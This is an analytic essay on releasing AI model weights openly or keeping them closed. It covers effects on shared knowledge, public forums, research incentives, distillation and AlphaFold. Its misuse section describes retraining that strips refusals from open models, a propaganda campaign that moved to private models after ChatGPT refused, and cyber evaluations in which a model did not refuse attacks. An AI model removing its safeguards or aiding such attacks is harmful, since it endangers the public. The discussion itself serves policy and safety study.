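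Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI can produce general knowledge, as AlphaFold did by predicting protein structures. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this in an extension of their model that adds a fixed amount of AI-generated general knowledge each period. The stock of general knowledge then never reaches zero, but more precise advice still lowers it. If AI's own discoveries grew with the quality of its advice, as Kallel and El Louadi suggest, better AI could raise the stock. The model therefore identifies a plausible harm from AI advice but doesn't show that any actual society is heading for collapse.

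### What the model implies for release

Acemoglu and colleagues do not discuss open or closed release, and their model does not include developers. The choice between open and closed release could still affect two quantities in the model: the precision of the advice people use and the number of people who pool what they learn.

Releasing a model's weights does not protect people's effort to learn things for themselves. A doctor who gets a good answer from Kimi K3 has the same reason to stop investigating as one who gets it from GPT-5.5. If open models are cheaper, they may even replace the effort of people who would not have paid for a closed model.

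A limit on precision would also be much easier to enforce on closed models. A regulator could order a few hosted services to add noise to their answers, but anyone with a model's weights could run it without the noise. If the danger of collapse were real and near, this would be a serious argument for keeping weights closed. But Kallel and El Louadi doubt that such limits are politically possible, since no company wants to make its product worse and countries would struggle to verify each other's compliance. They think rules within one profession are more realistic. A limit would also give today's patients worse advice for the sake of future ones, and a regulator who did not know the elasticity could do this without helping future patients at all.

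Pooling knowledge better requires no such sacrifice, but how people pool it matters as well as how many take part. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI aggregator, a system that learns from what people believe and feeds the result back to them. If the aggregator updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning. Aggregators trained on local or topic-specific data improve learning in every setting modelled, and replacing them with one global aggregator makes people worse informed about at least one thing.

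A nurses' association could fine-tune an open-weight model on its members' experience without depending on a developer's permission or prices, which gives some support to open release.

### Who keeps the record

An engineer who finds a rare fault in her company's software might ask about it on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. The question, the failed suggestions and the solution then stay on a page that anyone can read and that developers can use to train AI models. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* that the training data for Meta's early LLaMA models included text from Stack Exchange, the network Stack Overflow belongs to.

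If an engineer asks a hosted model for help and tells it that its first suggestion failed, the developer receives both the question and the correction. *Constraining Participation* (2024) describes how, by May 2023, ChatGPT also let users rate an answer and explain the rating in a text box. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the policies of six leading developers and found that all six train their models on users' chats. Her solution may therefore improve the answers other engineers get next year and give the developer a commercial advantage. But those engineers cannot read the exchange to see which suggestions failed, or point out that her solution breaks something else.

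If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, usually nobody else receives a record of the conversation. This protects their privacy best but adds the least to shared knowledge. If they use the same model through a hosting company, that company may keep a record. Publishing the weights gives people access to what the model learned in training, but it doesn't collect what they learn while using it.

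| Where she asks | Who can learn from the exchange |
|---|---|
| Public forum | Anyone, including developers |
| Hosted closed model | The developer, and its users indirectly through later models |
| Open model run by a hosting company | The host, if it keeps records |
| Open model on her own computer | Only she, unless she publishes it |

Some records of conversations with AI models are public, including the three collections used in *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), which are WildChat, LMSYS Chat and ShareChat. Privacy makes it hard to publish many more. In the survey in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82 per cent of respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive, and telling people the purpose was to create a public dataset made no significant difference. The engineer's conversation might also contain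 her employer's code.

A more promising approach is to publish the solution without the conversation. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that AI could help a developer turn a one-off fix into documentation that others can reuse, or help a doctor write up a difficult case. Either an open or a closed model could draft the page for the user to check before posting. A closed developer has less reason to offer this service, since its competitors could train on the result, so public bodies or professional associations may have to provide it.

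### What has happened to public forums

Stack Overflow has almost stopped receiving questions. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) compares that month's figure with the peak of 207,204 in March 2014. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead*, the decline began long before chatbots. AI therefore cannot explain all of it.

The fall since 2022 is still far too large to be a continuation of the old trend. *Stack Overflow logged 1,442 questions in July 2026* (Fernandez, 2026) gives yearly totals of 2,183,926 questions in 2016 and 1,336,266 in 2022, an average decline of about 8 per cent a year. At that rate the site would have received roughly a million questions in 2025, but it received 108,981.

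In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) warned that private chats could replace public exchanges and leave less open data for people and models to learn from. In 2024 they published an estimate that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25 per cent, relative to comparable sites, within six months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They found the largest falls for programming languages with more training data, where a chatbot is a better substitute for the site.

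The questions that remain are harder. Han and colleagues had an AI classifier rate a sample of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Over the three years after ChatGPT's launch, the share of basic questions fell from about 33 to 7 per cent, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 per cent. Basic questions declined mainly in subjects that already had plenty of data. Losing another copy of a question that people have already answered many times does little harm to shared knowledge.

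Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists, but their percentages are shares of a shrinking total. If the whole site followed the Python pattern, advanced questions would have fallen from about 200,000 in 2022 to under 60,000 in 2025. Programmers may be solving such problems in private, or they may no longer have them. Either way, the public record is gaining far fewer new solutions.

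The effect of AI can be hard to isolate. On a smaller site, the Stack Exchange forum for the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, yearly questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the median wait for a first answer grew from 3.35 to 12.83 hours. But *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) notes that questions had already fallen by 64 per cent during the cryptocurrency slump of 2018 to 2020, and that another slump coincided with the arrival of chatbots.

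Reddit, a site with thousands of discussion communities, does not show the same decline. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities. Posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1 per cent relative to the hobby communities in the first six months after ChatGPT's launch, and the results rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4 per cent. AI-written posts did not increase enough to hide a decline of the size earlier studies reported.

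Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated their analysis using 66 dates from before ChatGPT existed. They found false effects as large as the published ones, because different kinds of community were already growing or shrinking at different rates. This is a good reason to distrust small estimates from the first few months, but it does not explain why Stack Overflow's yearly questions fell by 92 per cent in three years. People may keep asking strangers about a lease because they want others' experience and sympathy as well as an answer, while a programmer can test a chatbot's suggestion immediately.

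The evidence on Wikipedia is also mixed. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) reviews studies that loosely suggest page views fell after ChatGPT's launch, though it is uncertain how much of the fall language models caused. The models also make it easier for new editors to start contributing, but raise the standard others expect of them.

People can also organise to add to a public resource using a model. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) studied WikiVault, a project that did this on Korean Wikipedia. Four weeks after a WikiVault edit, existing articles were about 2.6 times as long as expected from the trend in similar unedited articles, though longer articles are not necessarily more accurate. Page views of the edited articles had roughly doubled, with a wide 95 per cent interval of 1.06 to 3.77 times.

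The Stack Overflow and Reddit studies measure changes after the launch of ChatGPT, a closed service, so they cannot show whether open models have a different effect. People have the same incentive to ask a model instead of a forum whether the model is open or closed.

### Relying on an answer and understanding it

A patient can be justified in trusting a good doctor without knowing why the treatment works. Philosophers distinguish this kind of justification, which rests on the reliability of the source, from the kind that comes from understanding the reasons for a claim. Nobody has time to understand everything, so people must rely on others for much of what they know. But society also needs people in each field who understand the reasons, because they can notice when a usually reliable source is wrong or when a rule no longer fits the case. A parent can rely on a label for a child's dose,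 but a pharmacist ought to know why the dose is lower than an adult's.

People can easily come to rely on AI models, which can give them conclusions that somebody else reasoned out. If the models are right often enough, asking for the reasons starts to seem like a waste of time, and fewer people may learn to judge those reasons. Kallel and El Louadi discuss an experiment in which most people who wrote essays with a language model could not quote from their essays afterwards. They treat it as weak evidence because the study was small and short, and neuroscientists dispute what its brain measurements mean.

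Downloading a model's weights does little to help an ordinary user understand a claim, because she gets the same kind of answers as from a hosted service. Even a researcher who traces how a model produced a drug dose may not know why the dose is safe. To know that, she needs pharmacology and evidence from patients.

Independent experts who test a model's weights can tell a user how far to trust it. Her reliance on the model is then better justified, but she still doesn't learn the reasons for its answers. A tutor like the one Koralus proposes could help her work out those reasons, though she could avoid the tutor by opening another app.

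Institutions can do more to protect understanding by requiring people to practise. A hospital could have its pharmacists work out a sample of doses before seeing the model's answers, then discuss the disagreements and publish what they learn. In Acemoglu and colleagues' terms, this would make effort less elastic and add to the common stock of knowledge. The hospital could do this with either an open or a closed model.

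## Whether openness speeds research or starves it of money

Somebody has to pay for the research that produces new knowledge. Publishing an AI model lets more people build on it, but also lets rivals sell it without paying to train it. If companies respond by spending less on research, openness could spread today's knowledge quickly but result in less new knowledge later.

### Bostrom's trade-off

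In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom separates the short-term and medium-term effects of openness, which he defines as publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as practicable. The short-term case for openness is that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else, so free access lets more people benefit at very little cost. Economists call this static efficiency, meaning the best use of what already exists.

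Over a period long enough for new research, an economy's ability to produce new ideas, called dynamic efficiency, also matters. A firm that can't charge for an idea may not pay to find it. A temporary monopoly makes existing ideas more expensive, but it gives firms a reason to look for new ones.

Bostrom argues that if openness slowed progress only slightly, society could still benefit overall, whereas a large slowdown would probably outweigh the gains from wider access. Suppose openness immediately makes a society's knowledge 20 per cent more useful, because more people can apply it. If useful knowledge then grows by 4.9 per cent a year, compared with 5 per cent in a closed society, the closed society needs about 190 years to catch up. If openness cuts growth to 4 per cent, the closed society catches up in about 19 years. These numbers are invented, but people who agree about the benefits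 of access can similarly disagree about openness over fifty years because they expect different slowdowns.

Firms would still have some reasons to do research that they had to share. Original research keeps their staff skilled enough to understand other people's work. Copying takes time, so the firm that had the idea first gets a head start. A firm may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. In Bostrom's example, a mining company invents a way to reach difficult ore in its own mines and profits even if its competitors copy the method. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so a laboratory that forbids it may lose the best candidates. Openness also saves money on patent negotiations and duplicated work. Bostrom therefore thinks there may be no general answer to whether a rule requiring openness would speed up research or slow it down.

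Bostrom is more confident that openness speeds research when a single developer chooses to be more open than its commercial interest requires. A rule lowers what every firm can expect to earn from research, but one developer's choice leaves the others free to charge for theirs. If the developer would otherwise have spent the lost profit on something unrelated to research, its choice probably speeds up progress. However, a free product can drive out paid research, and in a 2003 growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul, this sometimes leaves society worse off. Bostrom considers openness safer in this respect for theory and better methods than for a product that competes directly with commercial ones. An open-weight model near the frontier is such a product, so his argument supports publishing a paper on training methods more clearly than it supports releasing Kimi K3.

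Bostrom also thought that faster AI progress would probably benefit society in the short and medium term, though he worried about later races between developers.

### Genes and mice

The sequencing of the human genome provides some of the best evidence on how restrictions hinder research. The public Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, required its laboratories to post each sequence online within 24 hours. Celera, a private firm, started in 1999 and published an incomplete draft in 2001. It then controlled commercial use of the genes that only it had sequenced until the public project sequenced them too, which happened by 2003 at the latest. Academics could use Celera's data for non-commercial research, but drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. Anyone who wanted to turn a discovery into a product had to negotiate a licence.

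Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared 1,682 Celera genes with other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a trait or disease, and 2.1 for each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3 per cent of the Celera genes and 5.4 per cent of the others. But the public project had deliberately targeted some medically important genes first, so Celera's may have been less promising from the start.

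Williams therefore ran two more tests. She followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased when Celera's control ended. She also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became free in 2002 with the 635 that became free in 2003. She found no sign in earlier publications that the first group was more promising. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers each year, but in 2008 scientists still knew less about the genes restricted for the extra year. Overall, Williams estimates that Celera's control reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent.

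Celera's restrictions were short-lived, and everyone knew they would end. They were also milder than those on closed AI models. Anyone who accepted Celera's terms could get a free copy of its data on a DVD, while nobody outside OpenAI can get the weights of GPT-5.5.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) found a similar effect in research on laboratory mice. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on the Oncomouse, a mouse engineered to develop cancer, and on Cre-lox mice, in which scientists can control a gene in chosen types of cell. Lecture slides from the Collège de France describe strict licences and substantial royalties on later discoveries, even for academics. In the late 1990s, agreements with the US National Institutes of Health eased these restrictions for academic researchers. The study compared the change in research using these mice with the change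 in research using engineered mice that the agreements did not cover.

Research on the affected mice increased significantly, mostly because scientists explored more varied questions. According to Williams, an early draft of the study put the rise in citations at 20 to 40 per cent. AcaWiki's summary, *Of mice and academics*, adds that most of the new citations came from researchers who had not cited that mouse's original paper before. Scientists did not create fewer new engineered mice after the change, which is some evidence against the fear that openness discourages invention. However, academic scientists depend much less than companies on selling access to what they make.

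Both studies measure what people do when they gain access to something that already exists, so they cannot show whether Celera would have sequenced anything if it had known it must give the results away. Williams acknowledges this. After Celera announced its plans, the public project moved its deadline from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited the competition. If Celera's hope of profit gave everyone the genome sooner, society may have gained overall, even though the restrictions held back research on particular genes.

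### Sharing unfinished work

Access to a finished tool seems to widen research, but access to rivals' unfinished work can narrow it. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) tested this in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* with 733 members of TopCoder, a website that runs programming contests. The members worked on a real problem from Harvard Medical School, writing a fast and accurate program to compare and label genetic sequences.

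Boudreau and Lakhani ranked the participants by skill and randomly split people of similar skill among three groups. For two weeks, one group could see every program its members submitted and how each scored. Another group saw only the scores until the contest ended. The third kept its programs secret for the first week and shared them in the second. Each group competed for $1,000 a week. In the group that shared from the start, half the money went to people whose earlier work the winners said they had used.

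Three experts then classified all 654 submissions by which of ten basic techniques they used, and found 56 different combinations. Immediate sharing reduced the number of participants and the effort they made. Participants also tried fewer approaches, because they tended to adopt whatever was already scoring well. Yet they produced better programs at lower cost. Much of the extra effort under secrecy went into approaches that turned out worse.

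Each arrangement had only one trial, so the result could partly reflect the people who happened to be in each group, although the mixed group's results pointed the same way. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against concluding that early sharing generally produces better solutions. They are more confident in the trade-off, which resembles the one in Zollman's model of scientists who share results too quickly. Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the experiment suggests that early sharing is more useful when an effective solution already exists, and that secrecy until the end is more useful when nobody has found one.

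This is a reason to treat AI weights and research plans differently. Downloaded weights are more like the mice, since a biologist can use them to study something the developer never considered. Continuous reports from inside every laboratory are more like the shared contest. Publishing finished models would therefore give society much of the benefit of openness, while some secrecy during development could keep the laboratories trying different approaches. The analogy isn't exact, because rivals can also learn from a published model which approach worked.

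### Why companies publish models for free

Companies have published strong models without any law requiring it, so some of the incentives Bostrom described must be working. Alibaba, for example, sells cloud services that run its Qwen models, so giving away the weights can bring it customers.

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to measure such incentives using data on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored each model's openness by its weights, licence, training data, design, and the freedom to fine-tune and run it. They then modelled companies deciding how open to be and software developers deciding which model to build on. A company can earn money from openness immediately if more developers adopt its model and buy related services. It can also benefit later if those developers' data, bug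 reports and fine-tuning methods help it improve its next model.

Leaving out fixed differences between companies, their estimate of the next model's quality is

q′ = 0.51q + 0.0005E + 0.034 ln S

Here q is the current model's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, E is the number of developers who have built on it, and S is the size of the next model. A hundred more developers are associated with an increase of 0.05 in the next model's quality, which is substantial given that the best model in the data scored 0.575. But the estimate comes from only 62 pairs of successive models, and the effect of developers is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level.

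Openness did less to attract developers as models improved. The estimated effect was 6.45 − 14.92q, where q is model quality. It is positive for the median model (q = 0.17) and negative when q is above about 0.43. Jamison and Yu suggest that the best models are too expensive for most developers to run themselves, so the weights are less useful to them. Companies also published less about their models as they approached the frontier. These findings give reason to doubt that commercial incentives will keep frontier models open. Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of its newest flagship fits the pattern, though China's proposed export controls may also explain it.

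Jamison and Yu conclude that immediate benefits cover less than half the cost of openness and that companies accept the rest for later gains. They inferred those costs by choosing figures that would make the companies' actual decisions profitable, assuming that each adopter was worth 2.5 units to the company. From those costs they estimated that an adopter was worth only 0.03 units, and they report that feeding this estimate back into the first step made the calculation unstable. The "later gains" may therefore include anything that makes companies publish more than immediate profit would justify, such as government encouragement or a wish to undercut a rival. The data also leave out closed models, so they cannot show how many companies would stop training if they had to publish.

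Investors may expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, tracked US government bonds around 23 open and 24 closed releases from late 2022 to 2025. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, the yield on 30-year bonds, relative to its trend, fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. A model's test scores, its distance from the frontier and its country of origin did not explain the difference.

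Yields tend to rise when people expect faster growth, because people who expect to be richer have less need to save. One interpretation is that investors expect open models to do more for growth. But yields could also rise because more firms borrow to build their own AI systems, or because investors fear a catastrophe and see less point in saving. Expected inflation moved as well, and the gap between open and closed releases was only a little over half as large for inflation-protected bonds. In some of Björkegren's checks, the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend. With so few releases, other news on the same dates could have substantially affected the results. The study is weak evidence about growth and provides no direct evidence about research.

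### How distillation reduces the reward for going first

Keeping weights closed only partly protects a company's investment, because rivals can train their own models on its model's answers. They still need a base model and computing power, but they avoid much of the expensive trial and error the first company went through to find out what good answers look like.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model and sells it for a year. After running costs, it earns $200 million a month while its model is the best available, and $20 million a month once a rival catches up and prices fall.

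| Months ahead of rivals | Earnings over the year | Profit after training costs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $1.32 billion | $320 million |
| 4 | $960 million | −$40 million |
| 0 (weights published at launch, rivals host the model at once) | $240 million | −$760 million |

With these invented figures, the company needs a lead of about 4.2 months to break even. Distillation that shortened its lead from six months to four would turn a profit into a loss, even if nobody stole the weights. Publishing at launch would be worse, unless the company earned enough from something else, such as cloud services.

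It is hard to say how far distillation has shortened anyone's lead, because rivals also catch up by doing their own research, hiring experienced staff and reading published papers. The White House's disputed accusation against Moonshot does not establish how much of Kimi K3's ability came from other models. Anthropic and OpenAI kept training new frontier models through 2026, so distillation has not removed their reason to invest.

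Distillation, the training of a small model on a large one's answers, could affect what the public can learn. A company worried about it can hide its model's reasoning, restrict who may open an account, or keep its best model for internal use. These defences also shut out honest researchers. If governments do nothing about distillation, companies may become more secretive, but strict rules against it could also stop a university from using the technique.

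Governments could instead pay companies to publish their models' weights. Williams suggests that a lump-sum reward might have served society better than Celera's restrictions, and mentions proposals for public bodies to buy out patents. In the example above, a company with a six-month lead would need about $1.08 billion for publishing at launch to be as profitable as staying closed. The payment would give the public the model while preserving the company's incentive to build the next one. Setting the price is difficult because the company knows much better than the government what its lead is worth and has an incentive to exaggerate.

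### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind has tried both open and restricted release with the same line of scientific models. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Scientists had traditionally worked out these structures by slow laboratory methods such as X-ray crystallography, as Jedlička (2026) explains in *Quo Vadis?*. In 2021 DeepMind released the code and weights of AlphaFold 2, so researchers could run the model on their own proteins and adapt it. It kept the training code private, so outsiders could not retrain the model until a group led from Columbia University wrote its own version.

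DeepMind was more restrictive with AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including potential drugs. It published a paper in May 2024 without the code and offered a website that limited daily predictions and banned commercial use. DeepMind had a commercial reason for the limits, because its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the model to develop drugs. Many scientists protested that they could not properly check or build on the work. In November, DeepMind released the code and let academics request the weights for non-commercial use.

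By then other groups were producing their own versions. The company Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 in November under a licence that allows commercial use. Both groups reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's.

Restricting AlphaFold 3 delayed wide access by about half a year and led several groups to spend money reproducing it. But their work gave science several separately trained models, including Boltz-1, which was more open than AlphaFold 3. The open release of AlphaFold 2 gave researchers immediate access but less reason to build a competitor. For a biologist with a protein to study in June 2024, the delay was simply a loss. Over decades, the extra models could be worth more than those six months if their errors differ enough.

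The replications don't show that secrecy is harmless. DeepMind had described AlphaFold 3's method in detail, and the other groups could also learn from AlphaFold 2's published code. A model whose method was also secret would be much harder to copy. Training a protein model also costs far less than training a frontier language model, so fewer groups could afford to replicate GPT-5.5.

### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

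A company can also publish what its model discovers without releasing the model. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Any mathematician can read them, use their results and look for mistakes without access to the model. This avoids much of the conflict in Bostrom's trade-off, because OpenAI can still sell access to the model later, and the manuscripts help advertise it.

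Mathematicians still have to check the proofs. Some of the results are formalised, meaning that their proofs are written in a language that a computer can verify step by step. For those, a mathematician mainly needs to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. For the rest, she has to follow the argument herself. If each manuscript took a referee 20 hours, checking all 722 would take 14,440 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. The formal proofs reduce that total, but a difficult paper can take far longer than 20 hours. The unformalised results don't become established knowledge until referees have checked them.

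Publishing the results without the model also lets OpenAI choose which problems the model works on. Outsiders can't tell from the manuscripts how often the model failed, or which problems OpenAI never gave it. In the mouse study, much of the benefit of openness came from researchers who used a tool to pursue directions that earlier users had not explored. Mathematicians can build on the answers in the 722 manuscripts, but someone with an unfashionable problem of her own cannot try the model on it until OpenAI gives her access.

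## Misuse of models that cannot be recalled

OpenAI delays honest researchers by keeping its mathematics model private, but it can also shut out anyone who would use the model to do harm. A developer that publishes its model's weights permanently loses the ability to shut out such users. Some misuse could damage a society's knowledge directly, through lies and forged evidence, or indirectly, through attacks that wreck research institutions or lead governments to restrict them.

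### Why nobody can take back published weights

A developer that finds hackers using its hosted model can close their accounts or withdraw the model, but it cannot control downloaded copies. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) points out that determined people can still find copies others have saved.

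Safeguards are just as hard to keep in place. Anyone who runs a copy can leave out the developer's filters, and further training can undo a model's refusals of dangerous requests, just as Perplexity's retraining removed most of DeepSeek R1's refusals on political topics. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of models whose makers deliberately removed every safeguard. OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model released in August 2025, alone has hundreds of such versions.

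Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data gives more lasting protection than adding defences afterwards. Bengio and colleagues report that it can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining. But it may also remove useful abilities, since a vaccine researcher needs some of the same biology as an attacker.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release, meaning the risk it adds, depends on what attackers already have. In this invented example, four groups planning the same attack all obtain the same new open-weight model.

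| What the group already has | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books and a search engine | 2% | 12% | 10 points |
| A hosted model whose safeguards sometimes fail | 7% | 12% | 5 points |
| A similar open-weight model | 12% | 12% | 0 |
| Its own team of experts | 60% | 61% | 1 point |

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks and compared the results with what other models, open and closed, could already do. It concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous and released it. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard changes as other models become more capable, and that OpenAI applied it without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

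Each release becomes part of the baseline against which the next is judged. If ten releases in a row each make a successful attack 5 per cent more likely than it was before, together they make it 63 per cent more likely. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases add up. A whole release regime therefore has to be compared with a world without comparable open-weight models.

### Persuasion and forged evidence

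*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs. People may hand over too much of their thinking to it, and feedback between people and models may narrow the range of ideas both draw on. Neither requires anyone to intend harm. The third is persuasion and manipulation, which people can use deliberately for political ends, to radicalise others or to escalate a conflict. Yang and colleagues expect the three to strengthen one another. For example, someone who has lost the habit of checking claims is probably easier to mislead. They also think AI could improve people's reasoning more than any earlier tool, though not by default.

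AI may help propagandists mainly by making propaganda cheaper to produce. In an experiment with 8,221 participants, summarised by Bengio and colleagues, AI-written political propaganda raised agreement with its claims by about 21 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda written by people. A campaign that already employs competent writers gains little persuasive power from such a model, but it can produce far more text in far more languages. Readers may also be poor at protecting themselves. In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people's feeling that they had learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

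Forged evidence can do damage even when nobody believes it. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an official takes bribes, and then sees a recording of him taking one. If such recordings surface for 90 per cent of corrupt officials and only 1 per cent of honest ones, she should now be about 91 per cent sure that he is corrupt. If easy forgery raises the figure for honest officials to 30 per cent, the same recording should leave her only 25 per cent sure. She has reasoned correctly both times, but a genuine recording is now much weaker evidence, and a guilty official can plausibly call it a fake.

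Hosted services can make forgeries easier to spot by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks an image or text as AI-generated. People can tamper with watermarks, and someone who runs a model privately can often avoid adding one. Once good models that don't add watermarks are in circulation, a missing watermark is only weak evidence that an image or text wasn't AI-generated, even if every hosted service adds one.

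### Campaigns on open-weight and hosted models

The best-documented influence campaign run on open-weight models is CopyCop, a covert Russian network. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by Recorded Future, a company that tracks online threats, attributes over 300 new websites to the network in 2025, most of them posing as local news outlets and some as a fact-checking organisation. The network runs its own uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3, so it has no account that an AI company could close. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped to fund the equipment. The network has also published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili for the first time.

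Recorded Future calls CopyCop's impact significant, but the Llama models may have contributed little to it. The stories that spread widely used forged documents, fake interviews with whistleblowers and deepfake videos. A Moscow research centre probably prepared this material, and a group of sympathetic influencers shared the stories. The models mostly rewrote ordinary news to fill the sites. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own stories or attracted any mention on social media. A year earlier, Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) had found that the network's new AI-generated articles got little or no amplification on social media.

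Campaigns on a hosted service had mixed success too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes several among the company's own users. In "No Bell", a user probably based in Russia had ChatGPT write articles about African politics, many of which appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, an academic who seems not to exist. In "Fish Food", a user linked to the Russian network Rybar generated seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six on X. One got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. An account's existing audience seems to have mattered much more than the use of AI.

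The most informative case on open release began in October 2025, when a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

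| Campaign | AI models | How it came to light | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCop | Altered Llama 3, run privately | Researchers traced its websites | High engagement for some stories, little for most sites |
| "No Bell" | Mainly ChatGPT | Meta tipped off OpenAI | African news sites, and a Facebook page with about 3,000 followers |
| "Fish Food" | ChatGPT | OpenAI linked the accounts to Rybar | From 57 to over 150,000 views for posts in one batch |
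| Campaign against Takaichi | ChatGPT refused; the wider operation ran DeepSeek and Qwen privately | The user asked ChatGPT to edit a report on it | Small numbers of posts on several platforms |

ChatGPT's refusal didn't stop the campaign against Takaichi. The operation had hundreds of staff and its own copies of DeepSeek and Qwen to use instead. But the public learned a good deal about it because the user returned to ChatGPT to edit his reports, which described thousands of fake accounts, forged documents and the impersonation of American officials. If he had edited them on a private copy of Qwen, OpenAI would not have found them.

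Four campaigns can't show which kind of model is more useful to propagandists. OpenAI can report only the campaigns it notices, and it bans accounts after they have produced material. Its controls also work unevenly. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT wrote posts and edited images for a China-linked group but refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident.

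So far, the direct damage to public knowledge looks modest. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or more effective than manipulation by humans, and only about 1 per cent of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classed as AI-generated. Distributing a message often costs more than writing it, and open weights don't lower that cost. This could change if people start getting most of their information from conversations with AI, because whoever supplies the assistant would already have an audience.

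### Attacks that damage the institutions of inquiry

Misuse could also damage knowledge without deceiving anyone. A cyberattack could destroy a university's records or shut down the computers its laboratories depend on. An engineered pandemic could kill researchers and close universities around the world. The government might then do further damage by banning whole classes of AI model, restricting what biologists publish or monitoring what scientists ask. Such controls would also slow the people looking for a cure. Özcan and colleagues, who value open models, warn that one misuse could end openness altogether. People who support open release for the sake of knowledge therefore have their own reason to worry about misuse.

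The best current evidence on cyberattacks comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AISI published in July 2026. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, the easiest suited to a technically minded novice and the hardest to someone with over ten years' experience in security. It also tested them on a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months before GLM-5.2.

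Open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. They were also cheaper to use. A long attempt on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model got less far. Safeguards hardly impeded the testers. But no one was defending the simulated networks, so the results overstate what these models could do against a well-protected target.

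AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare before attackers can get similar abilities without safeguards. It also warned that open models might not match the unusually large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. A later test suggests that they had not yet matched it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart found K3 to be the best open-weight model at offensive cyber tasks but well behind the leading American models. K3 did not refuse to help with the attacks.

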